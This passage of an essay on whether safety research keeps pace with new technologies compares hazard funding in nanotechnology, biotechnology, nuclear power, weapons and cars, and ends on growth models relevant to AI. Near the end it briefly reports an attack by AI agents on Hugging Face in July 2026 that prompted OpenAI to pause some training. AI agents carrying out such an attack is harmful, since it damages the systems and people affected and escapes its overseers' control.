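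The remedies in the study are mostly meant to make developers pay for hazard research without letting them control the results. Governments could tax products such as mobile phones and spend the money on the research. They could also require a company to deposit a bond before selling a new technology widely, and return it with interest if the feared harm didn't appear. Independent scientists would need access to the materials and test data, and administrative barriers would separate them from the companies that funded them.

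Hansen and Gee suggest spending 5% to 15% as much on hazard research as on research and development for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. The right figure would depend on how dangerous and new a technology seemed, how many people it might reach, and whether it would persist in the environment, build up in living things or spread widely. They concede that any figure is "somewhat arbitrary" because they knew of no comparable figures for asbestos, leaded petrol or the other historical cases that prompted the proposal.

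US nanotechnology research was within this range from 2012 until at least 2015, so the lower end was achievable. At the 2024 level of total spending, meeting it would have required between $112 million and $337 million. But a fixed percentage ties hazard spending to the size of the development budget. If agencies doubled their spending on nanoscale computer chips, the target would rise too, even if the chips posed no new danger.

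### Manageable hazards or fading attention?

A falling share could reflect progress, because once researchers have worked out how to measure nanoparticles and which properties make them harmful, they may need less money to check the next material. The research also produced reassuring results. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* describes tests in which government scientists cut, washed and scratched materials containing silver nanoparticles. The materials shed bits of plastic, but the scientists saw no free silver nanoparticles.

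Some dangers also turned out to have simple solutions. 3D printers give off tiny particles as they melt plastic or metal-filled filament. The Environmental Protection Agency advises keeping printers in well-ventilated rooms or protective cabinets and not spending hours near one that is running. For brittle metal-filled filament, gloves and hand-washing may be enough to limit exposure to metals. Once an agency can give such advice, it has less reason to keep funding the same research.

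Some of the oldest questions are still open. Scientists worried early on about carbon nanotubes, which are hollow fibres that resemble asbestos. US manufacturers were producing nanotube sheets and yarns on a commercial scale by 2016, but in April 2026 NIH was still planning to finish its analysis of whether long-term exposure to one common type of nanotube causes cancer. Judged by whether safety research comes before wide use, this analysis is at least ten years late.

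Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a similar case. In 2013 the European Commission promised up to €1 billion over ten years to develop it. More than a decade later, NIOSH had only a provisional exposure range to protect workers, not a formal limit.

Agencies have also turned to other hazards. The National Science and Technology Council lists tiny plastic fragments, wildfire smoke and 3D-printer fumes as areas of emphasis for 2025 and 2026. People don't make these particles on purpose, so research on them isn't mainly about the dangers of nanotechnology, although it uses the same microscopes and methods as nanotechnology research. For example, NIOSH researchers adapted a technique for studying carbon nanotubes so they could find plastic in human brains, kidneys and livers.

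This may be a sensible use of the money, since far more people breathe wildfire smoke than work with nanotubes. But even the 2.4% figure for 2024 therefore overstates how much went to the hazards of engineered materials. Use of those materials is still growing. The FDA reports that it is being asked to review more medical products that use nanotechnology.

The cost of testing also suggests that the work was unfinished when funding fell. *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) estimated that testing the nanomaterials already in use in the United States would cost $249 million if most were safe and needed only simple screening, and $1.18 billion if every one needed long-term animal studies. It estimated that thorough testing would take 34 to 53 years if companies spent plausible amounts on tests.

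Federal agencies had reported spending about $807 million on hazard research by 2015, more than three times the lower estimate. But much of that money paid for measuring instruments, basic biology and databases rather than for testing products one by one. NIH's research network, for instance, studied 26 materials in three years.

If agencies spent $49.1 million on tests every year, the whole amount estimated for 2025, the cheaper programme would take about five years and the thorough one 24. At the level requested for 2026, they would take 16 and 76 years. Both would take longer still because prices have risen since 2009. Companies could pay for the tests instead, as they often do for chemicals and drugs, but then the public would depend on developers to study the hazards of their own products.

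## Did safety research keep pace in biotechnology?

Safety research kept pace with genetic engineering in the 1970s. Biologists paused some of their own experiments, and government scientists tested one of the main fears before any company sold a drug made with the new technique. The later record is harder to judge, because biotechnology has no yearly budget for hazard research like the one the US government publishes for nanotechnology. The Human Genome Project reserved up to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social research. After 2001 the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on defence against biological attack, though some of that work may have created new dangers.

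### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the new DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, thought this might be dangerous, and Berg dropped the plan after discussing it with colleagues.

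*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how concerns about combining DNA spread from one group of biologists to the whole field. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described methods that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Biologists who heard him asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some types of experiment. As far as Grace could find, everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules.

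The rules set four levels of precaution based on an experiment's risk, and put off the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included physical barriers and biological safeguards, such as using a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory. NIH made the rules a condition of its funding. Companies didn't have to follow them, but widely did.

NIH also paid for experiments to find out how large the risks were. The best known tested whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus could infect mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, dates this work to 1976–77 in his memoir. NIH made a major revision of the rules in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. By 2015 the rules placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

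Recombinant DNA is a clear case of safety research arriving in time. Scientists recognised the hazard in 1972 and had reassuring evidence within about six years. The first recombinant drug, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. But the problem was unusually easy. Scientists already wanted to do the experiments that worried them, so they could test the danger directly. Famous biologists led the effort, and NIH could attach conditions to its grants. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

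It is much less clear that the rules prevented any harm. Grace concludes that the feared dangers were almost non-existent, and the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. To show why this matters, she imagines dangerous organisms escaping once a month and precautions halving that rate. If the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, half as many people would fall ill. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, the precautions would delay its destruction by about a month.

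The rules improved everyday laboratory safety. Rapid progress had drawn in scientists from other fields who had no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The rules forced these newcomers to learn to handle microbes safely. Some scientists still thought the effort was a mistake. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind, and at the end of the conference he voted against the organisers' document.

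Other critics think the scientists considered too few risks. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the conference's "narrow imagination of risk." The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, although one working group warned about military uses. The scientists also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt they couldn't reliably assess it. When companies began selling genetically modified crops, protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts and governments fought over imports.

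Many of those disputes were about patents, farmers' incomes and who gets to decide, which laboratory tests could not have settled. But the effect of modified crops on other species is a question for safety research, and it received hardly any attention at Asilomar, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Safety research caught up with the hazards that the scientists at Asilomar had chosen to consider. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so in private.

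### The genome project's 5%

Watson set up a different kind of safeguard in 1988, when he became director of the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of a person's DNA. He announced at a press conference that the project would pay for research on its own ethical and social effects, a move that *Adapt or perish?*, a history of such programmes, describes as sudden and unexpected. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, Watson initially set aside 3% of the budget and raised the figure to 5% in 1991. Congress required NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome budget on this research, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications), according to *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*.

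A fixed percentage like this, called a set-aside, keeps the share from falling as a field grows. US research on the hazards of nanotechnology had no set-aside.

Only part of the ELSI money went to safety research. *We have never been ELSI researchers* lists the programme's early priorities as privacy and fairness, the use of genetic tests in medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and education. A study of how insurers might misuse test results is meant to prevent harm, but a course that teaches doctors genetics mostly has other aims.

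The programme started quickly. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* describes a working group, formed in November 1990 under the psychologist Nancy Wexler, that guided grants from two government agencies. By September 1991, NIH's genome centre had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. NIH almost immediately became the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, so a shortage of existing researchers didn't stop the money from being spent.

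The research's effect is harder to judge. Participants in a January 1991 workshop asked how to protect genetic privacy and how to stop employers and insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers. The research probably helped, but the law came 17 years after the workshop, and many groups had lobbied for it.

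The most serious complaint is that the programme never steered the science. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher thought ELSI researchers concentrated on later social effects rather than which genetic research to do, and that they couldn't be truly independent while the genome project housed their programme. A 1996 commentary in *Science* criticised the programme's "blurry mandate" and its distance from the uses of genetics. An outside review in 2000 found that too few kinds of people were contributing.

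Watson's comments suggest the programme was partly defensive. "It kept us from being attacked," he said. He also feared that if he didn't start an ethics programme quickly, people would take the delay as evidence that he was secretly a eugenicist. That motive doesn't make the research worthless, but it helps explain why the programme had money but little authority over the sequencing. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes the same 5% set-aside in research on deliberately altering the climate, but with independent researchers.

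### Biodefence after 2001

Biodefence grew much faster. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending bill on 10 January 2002, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*. Project BioShield, a biodefence programme that *Anthrax revisited* puts at $5.6 billion, followed two years later. *Biosurveillance* cites a government report that puts total US spending on biodefence and disease monitoring at almost $32 billion by 2007.

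Total biodefence spending had reached $79 billion by about 2014, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, or roughly $6 billion a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports that the annual budget 13 years after the 2001 attacks was nearly 11 times its 2001 level.

*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes the whole $79 billion as research, which is probably too broad. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, list drug stockpiles, hospital planning and help for local health departments alongside research. In the 2002 bill alone, $1.1 billion of the $2.9 billion went to preparedness, disease surveillance and similar work. The totals therefore show how quickly funding can rise after a frightening attack, but they can't be used to calculate what share of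 biology research funding went to safety.

Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, the institute's own review, counts at least 60 major projects in fiscal years 2002 to 2004. The institute funded eight regional research centres and the construction of two national and nine regional containment laboratories. The wider effort also produced medicines. By about 2014, the government had added 11 new products to its emergency stockpile, and companies were developing another 80.

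Critics of the expansion argue that it put dangerous microbes in more places and gave more people access to them. *A Descriptive Analysis* counts well over 50 laboratories in operation or under construction worldwide at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Each experiment creates another chance of an accident, theft or sabotage. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance of a serious escape each year, the annual chance of at least one escape would be about 2% with ten laboratories and nearly 10% with 50. Each of the 50 would have to become about five times safer to bring the risk back down to 2%.

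The anthrax letters may be the strongest evidence for this argument. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent them, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

The surge may not have made people less safe overall. Scientists can't develop a vaccine against a dangerous microbe without handling it, and a new laboratory may be much safer than the one it replaces. Settling the question would require comparing the harm the medicines prevent with the harm the laboratories might cause, and both depend mostly on rare events. Because attacks like the one in 2001 are rare, the absence of another is weak evidence.

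### Disputes over dangerous pathogen research

Some biologists make pathogens more dangerous to learn how to defend against them. A long dispute over this work began in 2011, when it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters argued that the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Opponents thought that an accident or a copycat could cause the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent.

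The idea that such experiments needed special care was not new. According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the Fink report of 2004 had already identified most of the types of experiment that the US government now prohibits. (GOF, or "gain of function," means that a microbe acquires a new or stronger ability.) Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against risky virology, calls the report excellent but neglected.

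In October 2014, after mishaps at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had new guidance for reviewing such work. The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument over this research because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal origin.

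In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write stricter rules. The agencies issued the new policy in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit ban on such work. The policy replaces rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and classifies experiments by their possible results instead of by a list of pathogens.

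Scientists whose experiments could produce one of the banned results, but probably won't, can still apply for funding. An independent federal panel must first review the risks, if possible within 90 days. Applicants must state in writing whether their work falls into this group, and the panel may check up to a quarter of the proposals from those who say it doesn't. A scientist or university that gives a false answer can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded experiments, and it allows most work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents.

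Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording of the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight but thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the policy as an attempt to frighten scientists away from all infectious-disease research.

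The suspended projects suggest that these worries are reasonable. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now, and that about half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies also stopped some research on antibodies. If some of that work would have led to better treatments, the suspension is holding back safety research as well as dangerous experiments.

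The 1974 pause lasted about seven months, covered only a few types of experiment, and was followed by rules that NIH relaxed as evidence came in. The 2014 pause lasted three years, and the 2025 suspension will continue until agencies have published their guidance and set up the review panel. One reason for the difference may be that the experiments needed to settle the newer disputes are riskier. NIH could test bacteria carrying a mouse virus without creating anything likely to start an epidemic, but the surest way to learn whether an altered flu virus is dangerous is to create it.

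### Mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life depends on the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, they might fail to stop it, and many of the predators that normally eat bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

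Scientists noticed the danger of mirror life long before anyone studied it in detail. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would be inherently protected from attack by ordinary life. A *Wired* article made a similar point in 2010. The first detailed assessment appeared in December 2024, when 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They estimated that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times.

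JCVI, the research institute founded by Craig Venter, notes that several of the scientists had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves. They changed their minds after studying the risks. That makes their warning more persuasive, because they had a professional interest in finding the work safe. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it wasn't exceptionally dangerous, and they asked funders to say they wouldn't support it, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs.

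Funders responded fairly quickly. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several in the United States have said they won't fund attempts to create mirror life or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid making it possible. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria. Nobody at a meeting for Asilomar's 50th anniversary argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks, according to slides presented at the National Academies.

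But agreement about the final step doesn't settle which earlier steps to restrict. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds. Work on mirror molecules or artificial cells could bring it closer even if the researchers have another purpose. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* found no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor, and RAND is now studying the technical steps and possible rules. The American ban doesn't apply to private funders or other countries.

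Mirror life may be the most encouraging case in biotechnology in terms of timing. The detailed study came more than 30 years after the first warning, but before anyone could build the organism. The share of research devoted to safety is almost useless as a measure here. If nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria, nearly all the work on them is safety research, but progress in neighbouring fields could still make them easier to create.

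### Spending on laboratory biosafety

No reliable total appears to exist for spending on laboratory biosafety research, meaning studies of how accidents happen and which precautions prevent them. The biodefence totals combine research with medicines, buildings and emergency planning. The 4% hazard share for European biotechnology covers many other dangers, so it doesn't isolate spending on laboratory biosafety either.

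A useful total would separate research from ordinary safety costs. If a government spent $100 million on a containment laboratory and $1 million on studying its staff's mistakes, it could report $101 million in biosafety spending, of which only $1 million was for research. Spending by private companies and military laboratories would be even harder to count. The 2026 US policy requires universities to train their researchers every year, appoint review committees and write plans to reduce risks, but it provides no money to study which of these precautions work.

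## Did nuclear and car safety research grow only after accidents?

Accidents often redirect safety research, but in these cases they rarely started it. The United States began studying reactor accidents in the early 1950s, decades before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. The accident changed what researchers studied, but seven years later their inflation-adjusted budget was close to its pre-accident level. Research on nuclear weapon safety and car crashes also began before the events that made those subjects famous. In both fields, the longer delay was in getting people to use the findings.

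### Reactor research before Three Mile Island

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1975, sponsored hundreds of small safety experiments from the early 1950s onward. In 1967, 25 contractors were working on more than 50 safety projects, according to *Containing the Atom* by J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There had been some accidents by then, including one at an army reactor in Idaho that killed three operators in 1961, but no large commercial reactor had suffered a serious one.

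Much of this work dealt with accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt. In 1966 the AEC's outside safety advisers warned that molten fuel in the larger reactors then on order might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. They wanted a vigorous research programme on melting fuel and emergency cooling. Reactor manufacturers thought their designs were already safe enough, and an industry committee complained that researchers spent too much time on accidents with "only a remote probability of occurrence."

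The AEC chose to concentrate on emergency cooling, which was supposed to stop the fuel from melting. It planned to begin nuclear tests of the cooling in 1971 in a small Idaho reactor called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), but they didn't begin until late 1978.

One reason for the delay was the AEC's favourite project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC took money from LOFT and other safety research on ordinary reactors to develop breeders. Figures compiled by the physicist Cochran show federal spending on the main breeder design rising from $132.5 million in 1969 to $261.5 million in 1973, while spending on all other civilian fission work fell from $144.6 million to $94.8 million. Another reason, according to minutes in the NRC's files, was that White House budget officials questioned whether the AEC should pay for safety research when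 the reactor industry had become so large, or so the safety advisers heard.

The AEC finally changed its mind about funding more safety research after a failed experiment. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of the coolant flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had predicted the result. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors for the first time. The AEC also tried to keep the results quiet.

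After the news became public, the AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973. The hearings took 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, put safety research on ordinary reactors under a separate division and pushed for a much larger budget.

Congress then split the AEC in two. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished" compared with the part that developed reactors. The committee wanted regulators to have their own research office so they would no longer depend on the managers promoting the technology. Regulation's share of the AEC's combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development had already grown from 3.8% in 1969 to 13.4% in 1973. Most of that money paid for licensing and inspection,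 not research, but the increase shows that attention to safety was growing well before Three Mile Island.

The table sets the NRC's safety research beside federal spending on reactor development.

| Fiscal year | Safety research, $ million | Reactor development, $ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Not separate | 277 | Cochran |
| 1973 | Not separate | 356 | Cochran |
| 1975 | 52 | 724 (request) | National Academies; Senate Committee on Government Operations |
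| 1981 | 209 | – | National Academies |
| 1986 (planned) | 108 | 182 | National Academies |

The safety figures come from the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. The development figures for 1969 to 1975 cover all federal research on civilian nuclear fission, probably including safety. Sources disagree about some years. For 1973, for example, the Senate committee put the total at $406 million, $50 million more than Cochran did.

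Safety's share of this research rose from about 7% in 1975 to 37% in 1986, mostly because development spending collapsed, especially after Congress cancelled the main breeder project in 1983. The 1986 development figure also omits uranium enrichment, naval reactors and high-level waste, each of which had a larger budget than the NRC's safety research. Including all three would cut the 1986 share to less than 18%, although not all of that money paid for research.

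### What the Reactor Safety Study found

During the hearings, the AEC was trying to work out how likely a serious accident was. In 1957 a government laboratory had estimated that the worst plausible accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but it had no reliable way to estimate the probability. Later estimates varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes one 1960s estimate that allowed for a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance so low that, even by its most pessimistic figure, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one major accident.

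In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to do better. His *Reactor Safety Study* took two years and cost $3 million, according to Physics Today's *AEC study assesses risk to public as small*. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which engineers had developed for missiles. To build a fault tree, analysts start with a failure, such as a loss of emergency cooling, and work backwards through every combination of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They then estimate how often each part fails and combine the probabilities.

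Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails one time in 100, and a shared power supply that fails one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Adding the power failures gives about 11 cooling failures in 10,000 attempts. A third pump would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the power supply. If the plant has a pipe break once in 1,000 years, the chance of a break with no emergency cooling is about one in a million each year.

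Engineers can therefore use the method to decide where to focus their effort, even if the final probability is wrong. But analysts can miss a danger they don't think to include, or understate one by treating parts as independent when an earthquake or fire would disable them together. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables, nearly disabling one reactor's safety equipment.

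The final version of Rasmussen's study, published later that year, concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures and many other everyday dangers. Critics attacked its comparisons, data and calculations, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Lewis (1975), in *Nuclear reactor safety*, reported that an American Physical Society group had already asked for studies beyond those the government had scheduled.

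The study's more useful finding was that small leaks, combined with equipment failures and operators' mistakes, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden break of a large pipe. Small pipes and valves fail more often than large pipes, and a slow leak gives operators more chances to misunderstand the problem. Yet the National Academies found that the NRC's 1975 research programme still concentrated on large breaks. Four years before Three Mile Island, the NRC had evidence that it was studying the wrong kind of accident, but its research had only begun to change when the accident happened.

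### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let the reactor's coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the water flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Over the next two decades, researchers found no increase in cancer nearby that they could attribute to the accident.

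Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. The NRC set up an office to do this and improved operator training. It also expanded research on damaged fuel, on the release of radioactive material and on hydrogen, which had formed a bubble in the reactor and caused fears of an explosion. The expanded research included some of the work on melting fuel that the advisers had asked for in 1966.

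The accident's effect on the total budget is harder to judge. The NRC's research spending quadrupled between 1975 and 1981, but much of the increase was for work planned before the accident. The Idaho laboratory, home of LOFT, received about 40% of the money in both years, so its funding grew from about $21 million to $82 million.

By 1986, the increase in the NRC's spending on safety research had almost disappeared after inflation. In 1985 dollars, using the price adjustment that the National Academies applied to industry research, the NRC spent about $98 million in 1975, $255 million in 1981 and at most $108 million in 1986. Its budget request for 1986 made some of its deepest cuts in research, and Nuclear News' *1987 NRC budget* reported that work at the national laboratories would bear most of the next year's cut too.

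The NRC made most of the cuts by closing LOFT, reducing work on large leaks and cancelling research on advanced reactors. It protected the subjects that Three Mile Island had made urgent. Research on severe accidents grew, and spending on risk assessment, the kind of analysis Rasmussen had pioneered, doubled between 1981 and 1986. The accident had a lasting effect on researchers' priorities but affected their total budget only briefly.

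By contrast, the industry's nuclear research budget at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund together, did not surge after Three Mile Island. Adjusted for inflation, it was largest in 1978, the year before the accident. This budget is an imperfect measure of safety research, because only about a third of the nuclear division's 1985 spending was for safety, and the companies also paid for separate projects after the accident, including new models of severe accidents.

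The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 led to new reviews and some new research. After Fukushima, Congress told the Department of Energy to develop fuel that could survive longer without cooling. But spending on development has recovered far more than spending on safety research. Congress gave the department's nuclear energy office about $1.7 billion for 2024, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's entire budget, which covers licensing and inspection as well as research, was about $944 million.

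### Safety devices for nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosives to squeeze its core, so a fire or plane crash might set it off. With early American bombs, crews avoided this danger by keeping the core separate until they were preparing to use the weapon. In the 1950s designers began sealing the core inside so that weapons would be ready sooner. From 1955 the government tested whether setting off the explosives at a single point would cause a nuclear explosion. The design change prompted this research, which began before the best-known accidents.

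In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them completed most of its arming steps as it fell. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Two more B-52 crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, set off the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion.

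After Thule, the Defense Department set strict numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed a new electrical safety system. Its "strong links" are switches that block power to the detonators until they receive a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Its "weak links" are parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links can fail. Weapons with this system entered service in 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro. Chemists also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

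In 1990 a congressional panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, examined how many weapons had these protections. Just over half had the modern electrical system, and only about a quarter had the less sensitive explosives. The panel was particularly worried about the W88, a new submarine missile warhead. Its designers had chosen the older, more sensitive explosives because they were lighter, even though the warheads sat close to a rocket motor full of powerful propellant. New computer calculations also suggested that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than experts had believed.

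The accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule helped turn existing worries into better safety devices, but not every weapon got them. By 1990, engineers had known for more than a decade how to make most of the stockpile safer. Replacing old weapons was expensive, and using the safer explosives meant giving up some range or payload.

### Cars and medicines

Cars are a useful comparison because car crashes kill people steadily instead of in rare disasters, though cars aren't usually considered a dual-use technology. In the 1940s, Hugh DeHaven began research at Cornell University on why some people survive crashes, and a Volvo engineer designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. But manufacturers continued to sell many cars with rigid steering columns, hard dashboards and no seat belts.

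In July 1965, at Senator Abraham Ribicoff's hearings on car safety, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company spent on safety. The usual account puts the answer at about $1.25 million, or 0.07% of the previous year's profit of $1.7 billion. But General Motors' chairman said the figure covered only one "facet" of the company's safety work, and comparing it with profit doesn't show what share of research spending went to safety. The exchange was damaging because the executives seemed not to know the figures, but it is weak evidence of how much safety research the company did.

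In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of ignoring known dangers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the scandal helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass in 1966. The law let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and pay for research. No single crash led to the law, but about 51,000 Americans died on the roads in 1966.

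Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, and then to about 1.3 in 2023. The two drops are proportionally about the same, though the first took 45 years and the second took 57. From the long trend alone, the law seems to have made no difference, but the rate had risen in the early 1960s, so the earlier decline might not have continued without it.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had compensated for the new standards by taking more risks, which cancelled the benefit, partly through more collisions with pedestrians. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. A government analysis published in 2015 estimated that safety technology in vehicles had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Yet many drivers didn't wear belts until states began to require it in the 1980s. Better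 roads, faster medical care and campaigns against drunk driving also saved lives, so the decline wasn't due to research alone.

Drug regulation shows how a law can keep safety research going between disasters. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous liquid without testing it on animals, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. An American reviewer later used that law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the US market by asking for more evidence. The drug was then found to have caused severe birth defects around the world, and in 1962 Congress tightened the rules and required proof that drugs worked. Disasters prompted both laws, but the testing no longer depends on public alarm, because any company that wants to sell a new drug must pay for research on its safety.

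### Disasters that leave someone to learn

Three Mile Island was unusually informative because the damage was severe but contained. Engineers could later open the reactor and find out how the fuel had melted. In 1986 the Department of Energy was still spending about $30 million a year on the site, partly to remove and study the damaged core. An accidental hydrogen bomb explosion over North Carolina would have killed far more people and left much less evidence about the switch that failed.

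People may learn nothing from accidents that do too little damage, since they can easily treat them as proof that the safeguards work. Earlier valve failures at other reactors gave the industry nearly the same information as Three Mile Island with a tiny fraction of the damage, but the NRC began collecting reports of such failures only after Three Mile Island's core half melted. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was also survivable, and it alarmed OpenAI enough that the company paused some of its training.

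The designers of reactors, bombs and cars all got another chance after accidents, so history is a biased guide to how well people learn from them. If a technology's first serious accident were too large to recover from, safety research would have to rely on experiments, near misses and calculations made beforehand. The reactor record is only partly encouraging. A failed test in Idaho led to research funding without hurting anyone, but Rasmussen's warning about small leaks didn't prevent one from melting half a reactor core.

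## What do models say about whether safety research catches up?

In most formal models, safety research can catch up, but only under conditions that may not hold for AI. A rising share of funding doesn't help if the necessary work takes longer than the time available. Growth economists find good reasons for richer societies to invest more in safety, but those reasons matter only if governments act on them. In models of how researchers choose their subjects, a neglected subject can stay neglected until someone pays researchers to switch.

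### Growth rates

If safety spending grows at a yearly rate *g* and capability spending at a rate *h*, the ratio of safety to capability spending changes by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) each year. If safety spending grows 50% a year and capability spending 25%, the factor is 1.2, so a ratio of 5% becomes 6% after a year. The ratio rises whenever *g* is larger than *h*, but it can take decades to reach a useful level if it starts low.

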